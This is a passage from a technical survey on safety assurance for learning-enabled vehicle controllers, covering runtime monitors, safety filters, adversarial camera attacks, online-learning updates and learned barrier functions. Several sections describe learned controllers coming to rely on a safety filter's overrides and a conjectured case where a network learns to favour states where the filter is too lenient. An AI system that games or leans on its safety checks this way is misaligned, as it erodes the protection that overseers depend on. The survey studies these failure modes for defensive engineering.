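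A selector uses the monitor with the highest confidence. A contingency manager then orders normal speed, a slowdown or a halt, depending on the current and predicted distance from the centreline. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the estimates time to improve. A fourth monitor checks whether the camera images resemble the network's training data, which helps determine when the system returns to normal after an intervention.

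Cofer's team generated the selector and contingency manager from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct. They used one tool, AGREE, to verify contracts between the components, which state what each component assumes and guarantees, and another, Resolute, to connect the assurance argument to the architecture model. The argument relies on the diversity of the monitors, the proofs for the selector and manager, and the choice of response. It therefore makes a case for the whole architecture without using an invariance proof based on a barrier function.

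The team tested the system with networks it had deliberately trained badly. One was trained only on morning images and then guided the aircraft at 4 p.m., while another was trained only on afternoon images and guided it at noon. Both times, the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The tests are useful because a change in lighting is a realistic cause of perception failure. However, Cofer reports individual runs and gives no failure rate or figure for unnecessary stops.

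The monitors are also not fully independent of each other. Glare could affect both the network and the vision monitor, and a bad vision estimate could corrupt the GPS position it is supposed to correct. The inertial monitor doesn't depend on light, but it drifts quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute. Cofer asks whether engineers can always build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the learned component. Engineers can do this for a taxiing aircraft, partly because the aircraft can stop.

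*Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) studies the same task and extends a statistical analysis tool to help a centerline tracking system meet the assurance objectives of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA).

### Perception under attack

An attacker can choose errors that random tests would almost never produce, so a low error rate in ordinary operation is weak evidence of security. *GUARDIAN* (Rober, Rose and How, 2026) instead assumes a limit on how much an attacker can change each camera reading. Network verification tools then calculate every estimate the network could produce within that limit. The filter adds the network's ordinary error to these estimates and chooses a command for the resulting set of states.

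The calculation applies direct verification to the perception network. It shows how far a disturbed image can move the estimate, but calibration must still supply an error bound for the estimate from the undisturbed image. The theorem also requires the set of possible states to be small enough, which the filter must check during operation. In addition, a single direction of command must be safe for all the states near the boundary, and steering round an obstacle often violates this condition. When Rober, Jia and How later tested GUARDIAN on that task, it allowed collisions and often failed to reach the goal.

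In a simulated taxiing test, an attack drove the unfiltered aircraft off the runway, while the aircraft using GUARDIAN stayed on it. Each step took about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for the test's ten steps per second. But the network used images of only 8 by 16 pixels, and the vehicle model had only three state variables. A one-megapixel image has nearly 8,000 times as many pixels, so the result is weak evidence that the method would be fast enough for a full-size camera system.

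In *Secure Safety Filter*, Tan, Sundar and colleagues (2025) address attacks on an autopilot's sensors. Their method works out which states remain plausible despite the attack, then finds the safe command closest to the requested one. They tested it in simulation and on a real drone. The method relies on ordinary measurement noise staying within a limit, so an applicant would need separate evidence for that limit and for the assumptions about the attacker.

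## What holds and what fails when the controller keeps learning

An aircraft's online-learning controller may differ from the version the authority approved a week earlier. The invariance proof still holds because it covers every command the controller could request, including those it has not yet learned. Other parts of the assurance argument rely on observations of the approved version, so they may no longer hold after an update.

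### Why an update does not break the proof

The barrier theorem applies wherever a command comes from, so it does not depend on the network's parameters. After an update, the network outputs different commands, and the filter checks them against the same condition. The theorem's regularity condition still holds if updates happen between control cycles, because it allows the network's output to jump at isolated times.

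The filter has to provide this protection because the learning method usually does not. Schoellig and colleagues list no intrinsic guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning, which trains a controller without a model of the vehicle.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for a controller that is still learning. If the vehicle starts in the largest control invariant set that avoids failure, and the filter sends only commands that keep it there, the vehicle stays in the set whatever sequence of controllers a reinforcement-learning algorithm produces. The theorem also assumes that the filter leaves safe requests unchanged, but only the performance results need that assumption.

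They tested the idea on a simulated car that learned two tasks, driving to a goal among pillars and circling at speed inside a wall. One of their filters simulated each request followed by a fallback manoeuvre, and overrode the request if the car would not stop safely. With this filter, the car broke no constraint in five training runs of each task, about 1.25 million steps in all. Controllers behave erratically early in training, so this was a demanding test of whether a filter can handle changing requests. The other premises were easy to satisfy in simulation, where the car had no worn brakes and met no unexpected gusts.

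The theorem also assumes that the vehicle and the filter stay the same. A vehicle that learns in service for years will also age, and its braking deceleration may fall below the assumed 5 m/s². Engineers therefore still have to repeat the brake tests, even though the network updates did not affect the proof.

An applicant can also accidentally make the proof depend on the network. The braking vehicle needs a buffer of 6 mm to cover the time between commands if it can accelerate at 1 m/s², and 5 cm if it can accelerate at 5 m/s². Suppose the motor can deliver 5 m/s², but engineers chose the smaller buffer because the network never requested more than 1 m/s² in tests. An update that makes the network request higher acceleration would break this premise. If the filter limits acceleration to 1 m/s², the smaller buffer is enough whatever the network learns.

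### Learning within a certified set of controllers

Another way to separate safety from learning is to let the network choose only among controllers that engineers have already certified together. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built a list of 81 feedback controllers for a hovering quadcopter. A neural network picks one every tenth of a second, and no filter checks the result.

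Switching between controllers can make an error grow even if each controller is stable by itself. Suppose controller A turns a position error of 1 into a speed error of 3, and then back into a position error slightly below 1. Controller B turns a speed error of 3 into a position error of 9, and then back into a speed error slightly below 3. Either controller alone gradually removes the error, but a network that used A for the first swing and B for the second would turn a position error of 1 into a position error of 9.

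Tsai and colleagues rule this out with a single Lyapunov function for the whole list. They write the tracking error as a vector z of 14 numbers and use V = zᵀPz, where P is a fixed matrix. Under every controller on the list, V satisfies

V' ≤ -k₁‖z‖² + k₂r²

where k₁ and k₂ are positive constants and r limits how sharply the planned path can change. If m is the largest eigenvalue of P, then V is at most m‖z‖². On the boundary V = ρ, ‖z‖² is therefore at least ρ/m, which gives

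V' ≤ -k₁ρ/m + k₂r²

The right side is zero or negative if ρ is at least mk₂r²/k₁. The set V ≤ ρ is then forward invariant whichever controller is active, and switching does not make V jump because the error does not jump. This result holds however the network selects controllers, even if it keeps learning.

In simulation, the quadcopter started from 100 states, some close to the boundary of the set. It flew from each state with a fixed controller, with each of five trained networks, and with random choices from the list. All 700 flights stayed in the set. The random flights are the most relevant to online learning because they show what happens when the choices follow no sensible policy. In a separate comparison, the trained networks reduced the typical hovering error from 13.3 mm to 10.9 mm, so learning still modestly improved performance when restricted to the list.

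This approach avoids several problems of filtering. The network's choices never need to be challenged, because all of them are acceptable, and a program can easily check that the network's output is a number from 1 to 81. However, the approach is more restrictive than a filter, which can protect a network that sends any command for any task. This list serves only one task and excludes controllers that do not share the certificate.

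The certificate guarantees only that tracking error stays within limits, so the quadcopter could still hit an obstacle on the planned path. It also assumes an exact model, no delay and motors that never reach their limits. With a delay of 60 milliseconds, the certified list of controller settings still kept the quadcopter safe in every test, while a network using a second list without a shared certificate kept it safe in only 2%. The second list also covered a wider range of settings, including faster ones, which tend to tolerate delay poorly, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of the certificate. At 100 milliseconds, no controller kept the quadcopter safe.

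Tsai and colleagues froze their networks before testing them. Their theorem would cover a network that kept learning in flight, but their experiments tested continued learning only during training.

### Evidence that expires

An update affects the evidence in an assurance argument unevenly. The table shows what happens to the evidence for the braking vehicle.

| Evidence | Does it still apply after an update? |
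|---|---|
| Invariance proof | Yes, because it covers every request |
| Brake tests | Yes, unless the new driving style heats or wears the brakes more |
| Timing of the filter | Yes, if learning cannot slow the filter's computer |
| Camera error rates | Only for the conditions in which engineers measured them |
| Simulations of the network and filter together | No, they describe the earlier network |
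| Tests for hazards outside the filter's constraints | No, the new network may behave differently |
| Failure-free operating hours | Only the part that depends on the filter and vehicle |

The most serious loss is assurance about hazards that the constraints don't cover. Suppose the approved network starts braking gently 100 m from the obstacle, at 2 m/s², which gives a driver behind plenty of time to react. After an update, the network coasts at 20 m/s and leaves the braking to the ASIF. With α = 1 per second, the ASIF starts to brake at 60 m and reaches about 4 m/s² two seconds later. The vehicle still stops short of the obstacle, as the proof guarantees, but the car behind is now more likely to hit it. Tests of the approved network with a following car provide no evidence about this new behaviour.

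The same problem affects operating experience. If a fleet has flown 30,000 hours without a failure, the usual calculation gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10^-4 per hour. If each aircraft then learns separately, a fleet of 100 aircraft has 100 different controllers. An aircraft that updates its network every 100 hours has at most 100 hours of experience with its current version, so the same calculation gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.03 per hour.

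An applicant could try to treat the learning process itself as the subject of the test and combine the flight hours of all the controller's versions. This gives an upper bound on the average failure rate of the versions that have flown. It is weak evidence about the next version unless there is reason to think that version will resemble the earlier ones, and a controller that learns from new situations may gradually come to behave differently from them.

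Engineers can make some evidence last longer by testing the filter and vehicle without the network. They could request full acceleration towards the obstacle, or switch between full acceleration and full braking every cycle. If the filter and vehicle pass, the result still holds after the network is updated, although such tests cannot cover every possible sequence of requests.

### How the challenge rate changes the risk

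A filter with a valid proof can still fail in practice, because a premise may be false or a component may break. If c is the number of challenges per hour and q is the probability that the system fails to handle a challenge, then the rate of accidents from failed challenges is

λ = cq

Suppose the filter fails once in a million challenges. If the approved network causes one challenge every 1,000 hours, the failure rate is 10^-9 per hour. If an updated network causes one every hour, the failure rate is 10^-6 per hour, a thousand times higher, even though the filter has not changed. These figures, like those in the table, are illustrative.

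| Challenges per hour | Failures per hour if q = 10^-6 | Value of q needed for 10^-9 failures per hour | Failure-free challenges needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-3 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 3 × 10^6 |
| 10^-2 | 10^-8 | 10^-7 | 3 × 10^7 |
| 1 | 10^-6 | 10^-9 | 3 × 10^9 |

Testers can create challenges on purpose, so counting challenges is more practical than counting hours. If a simulated challenge lasts ten seconds, three million of them take about 347 days on one simulator running in real time, or three and a half days on a hundred. The last row still requires too many challenges to test. The applicant therefore needs evidence that challenges will remain rare, which is a claim about the network.

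The formula also assumes that q stays the same, but learning could change q too. Suppose the filter fails once in a million challenges on dry roads and once in 10,000 on wet ones. If 1% of challenges happen on wet roads, the average failure rate is about two per million challenges. If half of an updated network's challenges happen on wet roads, the average rises to about 50 per million, even if the number of challenges stays the same.

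For hidden faults, multiplying the two numbers can exaggerate the effect. Suppose a filter stops working without warning about once in 100,000 hours, and mechanics test it every ten hours. At one challenge per 1,000 hours, they will usually find the fault before a challenge occurs, and the accident rate is about 5 × 10^-8 per hour. At one challenge per hour, about nine in ten hidden faults lead to an accident before the next test, and the accident rate is about 9 × 10^-6 per hour. Challenges are 1,000 times as frequent, but the accident rate rises by a factor of only about 180 because each fault can cause at most one accident of this kind.

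An applicant also has to define what counts as one challenge. In a pendulum experiment from *Learning When to Act* (2026), the run-time assurance system intervened on 80.6% of steps when the network could choose the command but not the time until the next one. At that rate, a filter running ten times a second would change about 29,000 commands an hour. Consecutive interventions are hardly independent, so counting each one as a separate challenge would be misleading, but a long run of them may be riskier than a short one.

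### Learning to rely on the filter

Training a controller through a filter does not necessarily discourage it from making requests that the filter must override. In the setting that Oh and colleagues analyse, the reward depends only on the command the filter sends. At 20 m/s and 50 m from the obstacle, the ASIF replaces every request above -2.5 m/s² with -2.5 m/s². Requests of +1, 0 and -2.5 m/s² therefore earn the same reward, and training does not favour the safe one.

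Oh and colleagues prove that the best controller for this filtered environment, used with the same filter, performs as well as the best controller that is safe by itself. However, their result allows the controller to trigger the filter constantly. They also recommend the most permissive filter available, which lets the vehicle run closer to the boundary, where there is less room for model error.

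Engineers can discourage challenges by subtracting a penalty from the reward, such as w‖u_req - u‖², where u_req is the requested command, u is the command the filter sends, and w is a chosen weight. In the example, the penalty is 12.25w for a request of +1 m/s² and zero for a request of -2.5 m/s².

The main evidence on reliance comes from Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, then tested them with and without run-time assurance. They call a controller dependent if it needs run-time assurance to behave safely and successfully. They found that controllers sometimes become dependent, and that whether they do can vary with the random numbers used in training.

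In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) ran a similar comparison with a simulated quadcopter that had to fly a figure of eight slightly larger than its position limits allowed. The table gives results from both studies. The docking score is the share of successful attempts, and the quadcopter score is the total reward, with a maximum of 250.

| Task | Training | Score with filter | Score without filter |
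|---|---|---|---|
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Filter, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Filter, penalty | 89% | 92% |
| Quadcopter | No filter | 200 | 222 |
| Quadcopter | Filter, w = 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Quadcopter | Filter, w = 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Quadcopter | Filter, w = 100 | 202 | 202 |

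The docking results come from one training algorithm and one type of Simplex filter. With the same setup, the pendulum controllers succeeded every time with or without the filter, so controllers may rely on the filter less when the task is simple. The quadcopter results show that a large enough penalty can remove the reliance with only a small loss in performance. But a good score is not evidence of safety, since all the quadcopter controllers, including those with the largest penalty, broke constraints when Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues removed the filter.

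The type of filter may also matter. Hamilton and colleagues found that a Simplex filter with an explicit safe set was the best choice for training controllers that did not depend on the filter. They suggest that it lets the controller gather more varied experience because it intervenes only at the last moment, whereas an ASIF restricts the controller earlier. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately. An applicant who chooses an ASIF for its smooth corrections should therefore measure how much the controller relies on it.

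Training without the filter also causes problems. The quadcopter controllers trained that way lost about a tenth of their score when the filter was added, and their commands changed more abruptly. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) give a general reason in *FAITH* why performance can suffer. The filter makes the smallest change it can to each command, which is not always best for the task in the long run, and a controller trained without the filter cannot adapt to this. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, used the same filter during and after training for robots playing a competitive game, and argue that this teaches the controller to avoid unnecessary overrides. That is reasonable where an override makes the robot lose the game, but where overrides don't lower the reward, as in the braking example, the reward doesn't train the controller to avoid them.

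Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew each controller five times on a real drone with the filter on. Training with the filter raised the score by up to 20%. The largest model error they had measured was 0.1267, but they treated the larger values as outliers and set the filter to allow for errors of only up to 0.0515. The flights are useful evidence about performance, but the filter's guarantee did not cover every error they had measured.

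None of these experiments measured how the challenge rate changes when a controller learns for months in service. They show that a controller can come to rely on a filter when it trains with one, and online learning continues that training. The size of the effect in a real fleet is unknown.

Learning may also favour states in which a premise is weak. Suppose the speed sensor reads 18 m/s on a certain road surface when the vehicle is moving at 20 m/s. At 50 m from the obstacle, the filter then requires almost no braking, although the correct figure is 2.5 m/s². If the reward favours short journeys, the network receives more reward on that surface and may learn to choose it. None of these studies tested this mechanism, so it is conjecture, but it requires only a reward that increases when the filter is too lenient, not hostile intent.

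### Whether "no limitation" still holds

Rowanhill and colleagues mention online learning mainly as another reason why direct verification is impracticable. They give the same argument for frozen and online-learning networks and do not examine updates separately. They do ask applicants to keep the argument up to date, but in response to flaws and concerns that people discover rather than updates to the network.

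Their entry of no limitation for criterion 15.2.3, on verifying all the planned functions, was defensible only for the safety constraints. It still holds for those constraints because an update does not change the filter that enforces them. Other functions, such as keeping a place in a formation, are verified by testing the network, and an update invalidates those tests. An accurate entry for an online-learning network would state that the argument covers only the requirements the filter enforces and that the other functions must be verified again after each update.

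As already stated, the argument for criterion 14.3.3, on hazardous events, covers only the hazards that the constraints prevent. An applicant can cover the remaining hazards of a frozen network once, by other methods, but has to repeat that work whenever an online-learning network changes.

The finding that only these two criteria need an argument is also less certain. Unlike a frozen network, a learning algorithm stores new data and adjusts thousands of parameters, and the time this takes may vary. Unless that work runs on separate resources, the other criteria for software and computers may be harder to satisfy than they appeared in the screening.

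The 2023 paper does not consider whether learning could change how often the filter has to act, although Hobbs co-wrote both it and the earlier study of reliance. The evidence it lists includes plots of the vehicle's response in representative, extreme and off-nominal cases. If engineers record these plots with the network in control, the plots are valid only until the network's next update, but plots made with deliberately unsafe requests remain valid after it.

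### Freezing or gating updates

The simplest response is to freeze the controller between approved releases and retrain it only on the ground, so that the evidence again applies to the controller in use. This gives up the main benefit of online learning, because a network that waits weeks for approval cannot adapt to damage during a flight.

A faster alternative is to gate the updates, so that a candidate version takes control only after passing automatic tests. Tsai and colleagues used a similar procedure. They trained five networks, chose which version of each to keep, fixed all the settings, and only then tested them in 40 scenarios not used in training or selection. They used 40 new scenarios for a later experiment.

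If a version of the controller passes all 40 scenarios, a tester can say with 95% confidence that it would fail fewer than about 7% of similar scenarios. This test may be enough to catch a badly trained network behind a reliable filter, but it is far too weak to replace the filter.

Repeated updates also weaken a gate. If a bad version has a 5% chance of passing, and the learning algorithm submits 20 bad versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep this chance below 5%, the gate must pass no more than about 1 in 400 bad versions. The tests should also use new scenarios regularly, or the learning algorithm may produce versions that do well only on the familiar ones.

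Engineers can easily estimate a candidate's challenge rate by running it alongside the current version, without giving it control, and recording how often the filter would have changed the candidate's requests. This can reveal a large increase before the update takes effect, but it can also miss one, because the current version controls the vehicle during the test and the candidate might take the vehicle into situations that the current version avoids.

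For fast adaptation, the gate can restrict what learning may change. Engineers might let the network adjust a few parameters within limits they have tested, or choose from a certified list, as in the quadcopter work. The aircraft can then adapt within seconds, but only in ways that engineers anticipated.

### Isolating the learning software

The proof still holds after an update only if the update does not affect the filter. The learning software must not be able to alter the filter's code, model, constraints or sensor data. It must also not delay the filter. If a training step occupies a shared processor for 0.3 seconds, a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 6 m before the filter can send another command.

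The cleanest solution is to run the learning on a separate computer, connected to the filter by a link that carries only the requested command. The filter checks that each request is a valid number and does not wait if one is missing. A second computer adds weight, cost and power use, and the two computers may still share a power supply or cooling system whose failure would affect both. Engineers can instead divide one computer into protected partitions with fixed shares of memory and processor time, but they then need evidence that the partitions work.

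Isolation protects the filter's calculation but does not limit what the network requests, so even a perfectly isolated network can cause a thousand times as many challenges to the filter as before.

### Monitoring challenges and updating the argument

The vehicle can enforce the expected challenge rate as a limit, using a monitor that counts challenges and returns control to the last approved frozen version when the count exceeds an agreed number N in T hours. As long as that version rarely causes challenges, the failure rate from challenges stays close to or below Nq/T, whatever the online-learning network does. If q, the probability of failure per challenge, is 10^-6 and the target failure rate is 10^-9 per hour, the limit is one challenge per 1,000 hours.

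With this limit, the monitor would often remove a network that was performing as expected. A network that averages one challenge per 1,000 hours has a 26% chance of causing two or more in any given 1,000 hours. A higher limit requires a more reliable filter. The calculation also depends on q, which the monitor does not measure.

Large increases in the rate of challenges are easy to detect. If the rate jumps to one per hour, the second challenge comes after about two hours on average, and the risk up to then is about two in a million. A rise from one to two challenges per 1,000 hours is much harder to detect, because either rate could easily produce one or two challenges in that time. A fleet can combine its records to detect the change sooner if its aircraft share one network, but not if they learn separately. The monitor should record the size of each correction as well as the number, since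 a network that commands full acceleration near an obstacle is more worrying than one that brakes slightly too gently.

Dynamic assurance cases connect this kind of monitoring to the written argument. Denney, Pai and Habli wrote about dynamic safety cases in 2015. Asaadi and colleagues later proposed assurance cases that a computer can execute and evaluate during operation, according to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022). For the braking vehicle, one claim might be that challenges occur no more than once per 1,000 hours. The monitor would supply current evidence, and the case would mark the claim as unsupported if the rate exceeded that limit.

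Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, link safety indicators to the risk assessment behind a safety case, so that measurements in service lead to a revised estimate of the risk. Their example is an aircraft that taxis autonomously. They also outline what it means for the indicators and the safety case to be consistent, as a basis for building the method into their software tool, AdvoCATE.

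Revising an assurance argument is harder than recalculating confidence figures. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes software that calculates confidence in selected safety properties during a mission. It does not explain how those results should change the written argument between missions. A lower confidence figure may indicate a problem without identifying which claim to revise.

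Some of the revision can be automated. *Towards Continuous Assurance Case Creation for ADS with the Evidential Tool Bus* (2024) presents a tool that helps maintain an assurance case when the system or its requirements change, and notes that several other tools lack this ability. Software can rerun simulations and code analyses after every update, but expert reviews and flight tests are harder to automate. Rowanhill and colleagues list six items of peer and expert review, so frequent updates could still require a lot of human work if those reviews cover the network's behaviour.

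An authority would also have to decide how much of the argument may change without its approval. If the software can weaken a claim whenever the evidence no longer supports it, the argument will always appear sound, even as the vehicle becomes less safe. A more cautious arrangement fixes the claims and limits in advance and lets the software update only the measurements. When a measurement goes outside its limit, the vehicle returns to the frozen version until people have reviewed the case.

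## When the safety filter itself contains learned parts

The argument has so far relied on a safe set that engineers derived from a fixed model of the vehicle. Deriving the set this way becomes impractical for vehicles with many state variables, but a neural network can learn an approximate one from samples. Data from service can also improve the vehicle model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes the dilemma engineers face when they have to fix the model in advance. Assuming large model errors shrinks the safe set and restricts the primary controller, but if engineers assume small errors, the guarantee may not apply to the real vehicle.

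Putting a learned part inside the filter can remove the argument's main advantage, which is that the proof does not depend on anything learned. Whether it does depends on the part's role. Some filters simulate every backup plan before relying on it, so a neural network can propose the plans without weakening the proof, because the filter rejects bad ones. But if a network defines the safe set, its errors can make the filter pass an unsafe command.

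### Verifying a trained barrier function

To train a neural barrier function, engineers choose sample states and penalise the network wherever it breaks one of the barrier conditions. A network can satisfy the conditions at 10,000 samples and still break them at a state in between. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) point out in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* that training guides the network towards a correct barrier function but does not guarantee one. A good training score therefore does not support an invariance claim, and engineers have to verify the finished network.

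Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, look for a region on which a trained network is provably a barrier function. They work in discrete time. If h is nonnegative on the safe set, their condition is

h(next state) ≥ γ h(present state)

where γ is zero or a positive number. A vehicle with h ≥ 0 now therefore has h ≥ 0 after the next step.

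Their algorithm divides the permitted states into boxes. For each box, a network verification tool bounds the value of h one step later. The algorithm keeps the box if the bounds show that h will be nonnegative from every state in it, and otherwise splits the box and tries again. It then traces the edge of the set h ≥ 0. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat surface, and these surfaces divide the state space into regions where h is linear. Starting from a state inside the set, the algorithm moves from region to region until it has found the whole connected piece, then checks that this piece lies within the boxes it kept. In discrete time, the vehicle could jump to a separate piece of the set that contains forbidden states, so the algorithm also checks that no other piece can be reached in one step.

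On a laptop, the algorithm took under 10 seconds to certify a region for an inverted pendulum with two state variables, using a barrier network with only 20 hidden units. It took about 18 seconds for a bicycle model with three state variables, using a network with only 10. With two state variables, doubling the number of hidden units roughly quadrupled the time for tracing the set. If the same growth law held with 12 state variables, doubling the units would multiply that time by about 4,000. The algorithm can fail to find a region when one exists, but any region it returns is invariant in the model.

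Vaisi and colleagues trained one network on 2,000 samples to imitate a pendulum's equations and another to control it, then proved invariance for the two networks together. The resulting claim is certain for the networks but doesn't extend to the real pendulum, because the proof makes no allowance for the difference between the pendulum and the first network. An applicant who can bound this difference and repeat the check with an allowance for it can make a claim about the vehicle that is certain provided the stated bound holds.

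A reviewer should also check the constants. Vaisi and colleagues used an estimated Lipschitz constant of 0.8 to bound how far the pendulum can move in one step, but the pendulum's equations imply a constant of at least 1.01. Either the estimate is too low or the network models the pendulum poorly. The discrepancy probably does no harm here, because their formula makes the search region much larger than one step requires, but a tighter formula would not have compensated for the error.

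The proof covers only the controller that Vaisi and colleagues trained. An applicant can still make the argument independent of the primary controller by using the certified controller as the backup in a Simplex filter, with the certified region as the safe set. The applicant must then also show that the backup's commands stay within the actuator limits.

### Certification by sampling

Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, do not need the vehicle model to be a network. They check a slightly stricter condition at sample states and use Lipschitz constants to extend the result to the states in between. At each sample, the condition is

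h(next state) ≥ (1 - α) h(present state) + δ

where α, here between 0 and 1, is the share of the margin that one step may use up, and δ is a small reserve. A state within a distance ε of the sample leads to a next state within L_f ε of the sample's next state, where L_f is the Lipschitz constant of the vehicle's motion. The value of h there can be lower by at most L_h L_f ε, where L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h. If the present margin is at least m, the neighbouring state is therefore also safe after one step when

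ε ≤ [(1 - α)m + δ] / (L_h L_f)

The samples can be farther apart deep inside the set, where the margin m is large. In Mulagaleti and Del Prete's example, L_h is about 1.69, L_f about 1.43, α is 0.2 and δ is 0.01. With these values, every state on the boundary must lie within about 0.004 of a sample, but a distance of 0.17 is enough where m is 0.5. They divided the set into 11 layers with different spacing, which reduced the number of samples in one test from about 2.1 million to 112,000.

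The example has only two state variables, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. If every two additional variables multiplied the number of samples by 112,000, a rigid aircraft with 12 state variables would need about 2 × 10^30 samples. Spacing the samples better in layers only postpones this problem.

If the samples form a regular grid that is fine enough everywhere, the result is certain for the model, provided the Lipschitz constants are correct. With random samples, it holds with a confidence of at least (1 - θ)^q, where q is the number of layers and θ is the permitted chance of error in each. With θ = 1% and 32 layers, this bound is only 72%. Reducing θ to about 0.03% raises it to 99% and takes only about 1.7 times as many samples. A confidence of 99% means that the procedure would approve an invalid function at most 1% of the time. It does not limit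 the vehicle's failure rate, because a vehicle with an invalid function might leave the set on every trip.

Mulagaleti and Del Prete suggest estimating L_f from sampled pairs of states. This is a weak point because the pairs can miss the true maximum, as with the constants in the Segway filter. If L_f were actually 2, the samples would be about 40% too far apart and the certificate would be invalid. An applicant needs an upper bound on L_f, for example from the equations of motion.

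### Checking and repairing the function in service

The vehicle will never visit most of the states that these methods check. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) verify only the part of the state space that the vehicle is about to enter. At each observation, their monitor calculates a region containing every state the vehicle could reach within a chosen time and checks the barrier conditions throughout that region. If the check fails, the monitor triggers a fail-safe response.

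The calculation must finish before the next observation and look ahead by the required warning time plus two observation intervals. The braking vehicle takes 4 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so with observations every 0.1 s the monitor must look 4.2 seconds ahead. Henzinger and colleagues argue that checking a single path takes exponentially fewer points than checking the whole state space. The reduction is smaller in practice, because uncertainty about the next few seconds turns the path into a region with as many dimensions as the state.

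The resulting claim is certain until the end of the lookahead time, provided the calculated region contains the vehicle's motion. It is not a claim of invariance, because the next check may fail. The applicant must therefore also prove that the fail-safe response works from every state in which it might take over. Henzinger and colleagues report that, in a satellite rendezvous case study, the monitor detected faulty certificates with little extra computation.

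Yu and colleagues use monitoring to repair the barrier function instead. Their monitors record states where the vehicle breaks a safety rule or a barrier condition, or is about to. A learning algorithm then retrains the controller and the barrier function on those states, and the cycle repeats until the monitors find no more violations. The method doesn't need a model of the vehicle, but Yu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee correctness without a model unless they make further assumptions.

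An applicant can therefore present the result only as a test record. If the final version completes 300 independent runs without a violation, the failure rate in similar runs is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Repairing the barrier function in service also changes the filter, so any earlier verification of the function no longer applies. It would be safer to keep the function fixed in service, like a frozen controller, and to repair and verify it on the ground.

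### Learning the vehicle model

A filter can also keep a formula that engineers derived and learn only the vehicle's physical parameters. An adaptive barrier function contains an unknown constant that the filter estimates in operation. For the braking vehicle, this could be the maximum deceleration a in h = d - v²/(2a). As in any worst-case design, the filter has to use a value that the brakes are sure to reach, a_min, rather than its best estimate. If the estimate is 4.8 m/s² and may be wrong by up to 0.3, a_min is 4.5 m/s², and the vehicle needs 44.4 m to stop from 20 m/s instead of 41.7 m. When better measurements raise a_min, h rises too, so the update cannot take the vehicle out of the safe set. The invariance claim remains certain as long as the estimation error stays within its stated bound.

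Fisac and colleagues treat the harder case in which the unknown part of the motion varies from state to state. They model it as a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at nearby states are correlated. Each measurement reduces the uncertainty around the state where the vehicle took it. If the standard deviation is s before any data and σ for the measurement noise, a single measurement reduces the variance at another state to

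s² [1 - ρ²s²/(s² + σ²)]

where ρ is the correlation between the two states. Suppose that s is 0.5 m/s² for the error in braking and σ is 0.1 m/s². After one measurement, the standard deviation is about 0.1 at the measured state, 0.44 at a state with correlation 0.5, and still 0.5 far away. With limits at three standard deviations around zero, the vehicle can count on about 4.7 m/s² where it has data and 3.5 m/s² where it has none. If these values applied throughout a stop from 20 m/s, it would need about 42.5 m in one case and 57 m in the other.

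Fisac and colleagues use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to compute the largest safe set for these limits. Their filter leaves the primary controller free inside the set and applies the safest available command on the boundary. They acknowledge that Gaussian processes, like reachability, scale poorly to complex models.

Fisac and colleagues prove that the guarantee holds even if the true disturbance lies within the learned limits only in states where the safety margin has one particular value. Suppose the model is wrong only on a patch of gravel covering the last 5 m before an obstacle. A filter that never lets the margin fall below 5 m keeps the vehicle off the gravel, so the error does not affect the guarantee. Choosing such a margin in advance is difficult, however, because the filter has no information about where its model is wrong.

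The probability that the limits are correct is easy to overstate. Limits at three standard deviations contain the true value about 99.7% of the time at any one state, but the theorem needs them to be correct along a whole boundary. If the boundary had 100 places with independent errors, all the limits would be correct only about 76% of the time. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (2018) addresses part of this problem by deriving confidence limits for whole predicted trajectories. Repeated updates add more chances of error. An applicant can keep the total probability of error below p by allowing p/2 for the first update, p/4 for the next and so on, but this makes the limits gradually wider.

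All these probabilities depend on the assumed correlations. A model built on the assumption that braking varies smoothly along the road will be overconfident about a sudden patch of ice. Schoellig and colleagues similarly warn that Bayesian linear regression becomes overconfident if engineers choose the wrong functions to describe the vehicle. The claim for a Gaussian-process filter is therefore probabilistic and needs evidence that the assumed correlations suit the vehicle and its surroundings.

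Because the model may be wrong, Fisac and colleagues' filter also compares it with new measurements between updates, and intervenes early if confidence in the model falls. In their experiment, a small quadrotor learned to fly a vertical path close to the ground without crashing. When they switched on a fan it had not encountered before, the filter detected the mismatch and kept the quadrotor out of the uncertain region. They show that the same disturbance can cause a crash without this check.

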